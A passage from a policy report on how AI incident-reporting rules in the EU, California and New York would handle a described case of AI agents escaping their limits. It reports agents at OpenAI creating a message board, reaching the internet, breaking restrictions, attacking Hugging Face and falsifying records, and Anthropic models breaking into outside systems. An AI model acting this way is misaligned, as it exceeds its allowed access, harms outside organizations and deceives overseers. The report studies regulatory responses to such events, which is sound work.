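| UK AI Security Institute | None | Those it finds or learns about | Partly, since companies control access | Mainly capabilities, not incidents | None |
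| China | Illegal content and network incidents | No | Yes, state regulators | None required | None |
| Commitments of 2023 and 2024 | Companies set their own | No | No | No | Public criticism |

The laws are weakest on near misses. Even the AI Office, which has the broadest powers to investigate, may not learn of an event unless it causes harm or the company chooses to report it.

The triggers also differ from the fixed criteria that nuclear plants use, because they lead to a report rather than a halt. No rule in force in the EU or the United States automatically stops a training run or evaluation when an agent escapes.

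### Would any rule have caught the warnings at OpenAI?

An OpenAI team noticed the message board and internet access in late May, and the agents' activity triggered an alert on June 27. Neither event had caused any known death, injury or serious damage, so neither clearly qualified as a serious incident under EU rules. Under SB 53, only the clause on deception could have applied. The agents had broken their restrictions, but little in the published record suggests that staff could have recognized deception at that point.

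The table shows when a report on the June 27 alert would have been due under each rule, had that rule covered it.

| Rule | Did it cover the alert? | Who would have received the report | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably not | AI Office | July 2 |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | July 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | State of New York | June 30 |
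| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, but possibly | Attorney general | June 30 |

A report under SB 53 could therefore have arrived on the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. A report on the May signals would have been due by mid-June under any of these deadlines.

A timely report might not have prevented the intrusion. California requires little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and an emergency office could not have repaired OpenAI's network. Filing might have helped more inside the company, because someone would have had to describe the message board in writing and get senior approval. OpenAI's security leaders might then have learned of the board before July.

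The intrusion is a closer case. Arnold and Llerena applied SB 53's deception clause to it in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to elicit deception, since it measured hacking on set tasks. They thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

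At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold." METR's later finding that some agents had falsified records strengthens the case that there was deception, but the office does not appear to have changed its position. It told Mission Local in September that the law is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

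Arnold and Llerena's most convincing objection is that SB 53 requires a company to know too much before it must report. Finding out whether a model deceived anyone, or has become more dangerous, can take weeks. A better trigger would be something staff can observe immediately, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission.

### Investigations so far

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in the fall because it judged the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations in the EU. Stanciuc reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the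 replies and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

The intrusion also took place in July, before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, although the duties already applied. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for that conduct. The Commission might have an easier case if it found that OpenAI's risk assessment had remained weak after that date.

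California's attorney general has announced an investigation, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which argues that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. The complaint could become an important test of whether California will hold a company to its own framework. If the state's attorney general takes no action on clear violations, the frameworks will remain close to voluntary.

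It is hard to judge compliance from the lack of public cases, because developers file incident reports confidentially and California's first yearly totals are not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI originally opposed California's SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Ziosi (2026) also concluded in *Trust but Verify* that California would need to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

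### Would broader rules flood regulators?

If companies had to report every near miss, regulators could receive more reports than they could read. Suppose a developer's agents perform 500 million tasks a year, and one in 100,000 involves a near miss. The developer would have to file 5,000 reports a year, or about 14 a day. A high reporting threshold avoids this problem but discards most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

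Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that mandatory reports usually cover severe harm, while near misses are more often reported voluntarily. A company can send a short notice soon after a severe incident and add details later, so officials can decide quickly whether to respond. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, in which companies could combine cases and remove identifying details. The developer in the example could send a quarterly table of near misses by type, with a few cases described in full. If it also reported the number of tasks, regulators could calculate the near-miss rate.

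The definitions need to be precise, because companies exploit vague ones. When car defects were investigated, manufacturers denied that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems it had disputed. A narrow exemption can be equally harmful. Some states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. When states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research by Aniket Kesari that Wei and Heim describe. SB 53 has a similar loophole, because it counts the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury.

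### Would they make companies less candid?

A company that expects a fine or lawsuit may write less down, interpret incidents in its own favor or avoid looking for them. The last problem is especially serious for AI, because reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems as early as January 2026, but the company did not know until the summer, so no reporting deadline had started before then.

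Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems meant to help people learn and those meant to hold companies accountable often need opposite designs, and suggest that governments may need to run them separately. Aviation already separates them, and NASA has received more than two million voluntary reports. In a survey of health workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

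Copying aviation's system does not guarantee success. American railroads set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would participate as willingly as airlines, because the developers compete intensely and guard technical details. Labor unions, which help run some aviation reporting programs, are also almost absent from the AI industry.

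For AI, it seems better to require reports of a short list of observable events, such as unauthorized access to another organization's systems, and to protect voluntary reports of smaller events. California already has part of this structure, since its emergency office receives the reports and only the attorney general can sue. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies, and the law does not protect a company's honest report of a near miss from being used in an enforcement case.

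Compulsory reporting can also improve behavior directly. Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because companies took more care. That benefit may justify some loss of candor, as long as regulators can check the logs themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A law that required only automated monitoring would therefore miss many incidents. Developers would also need to give users, and the organizations their agents affect, an easy way to report them.
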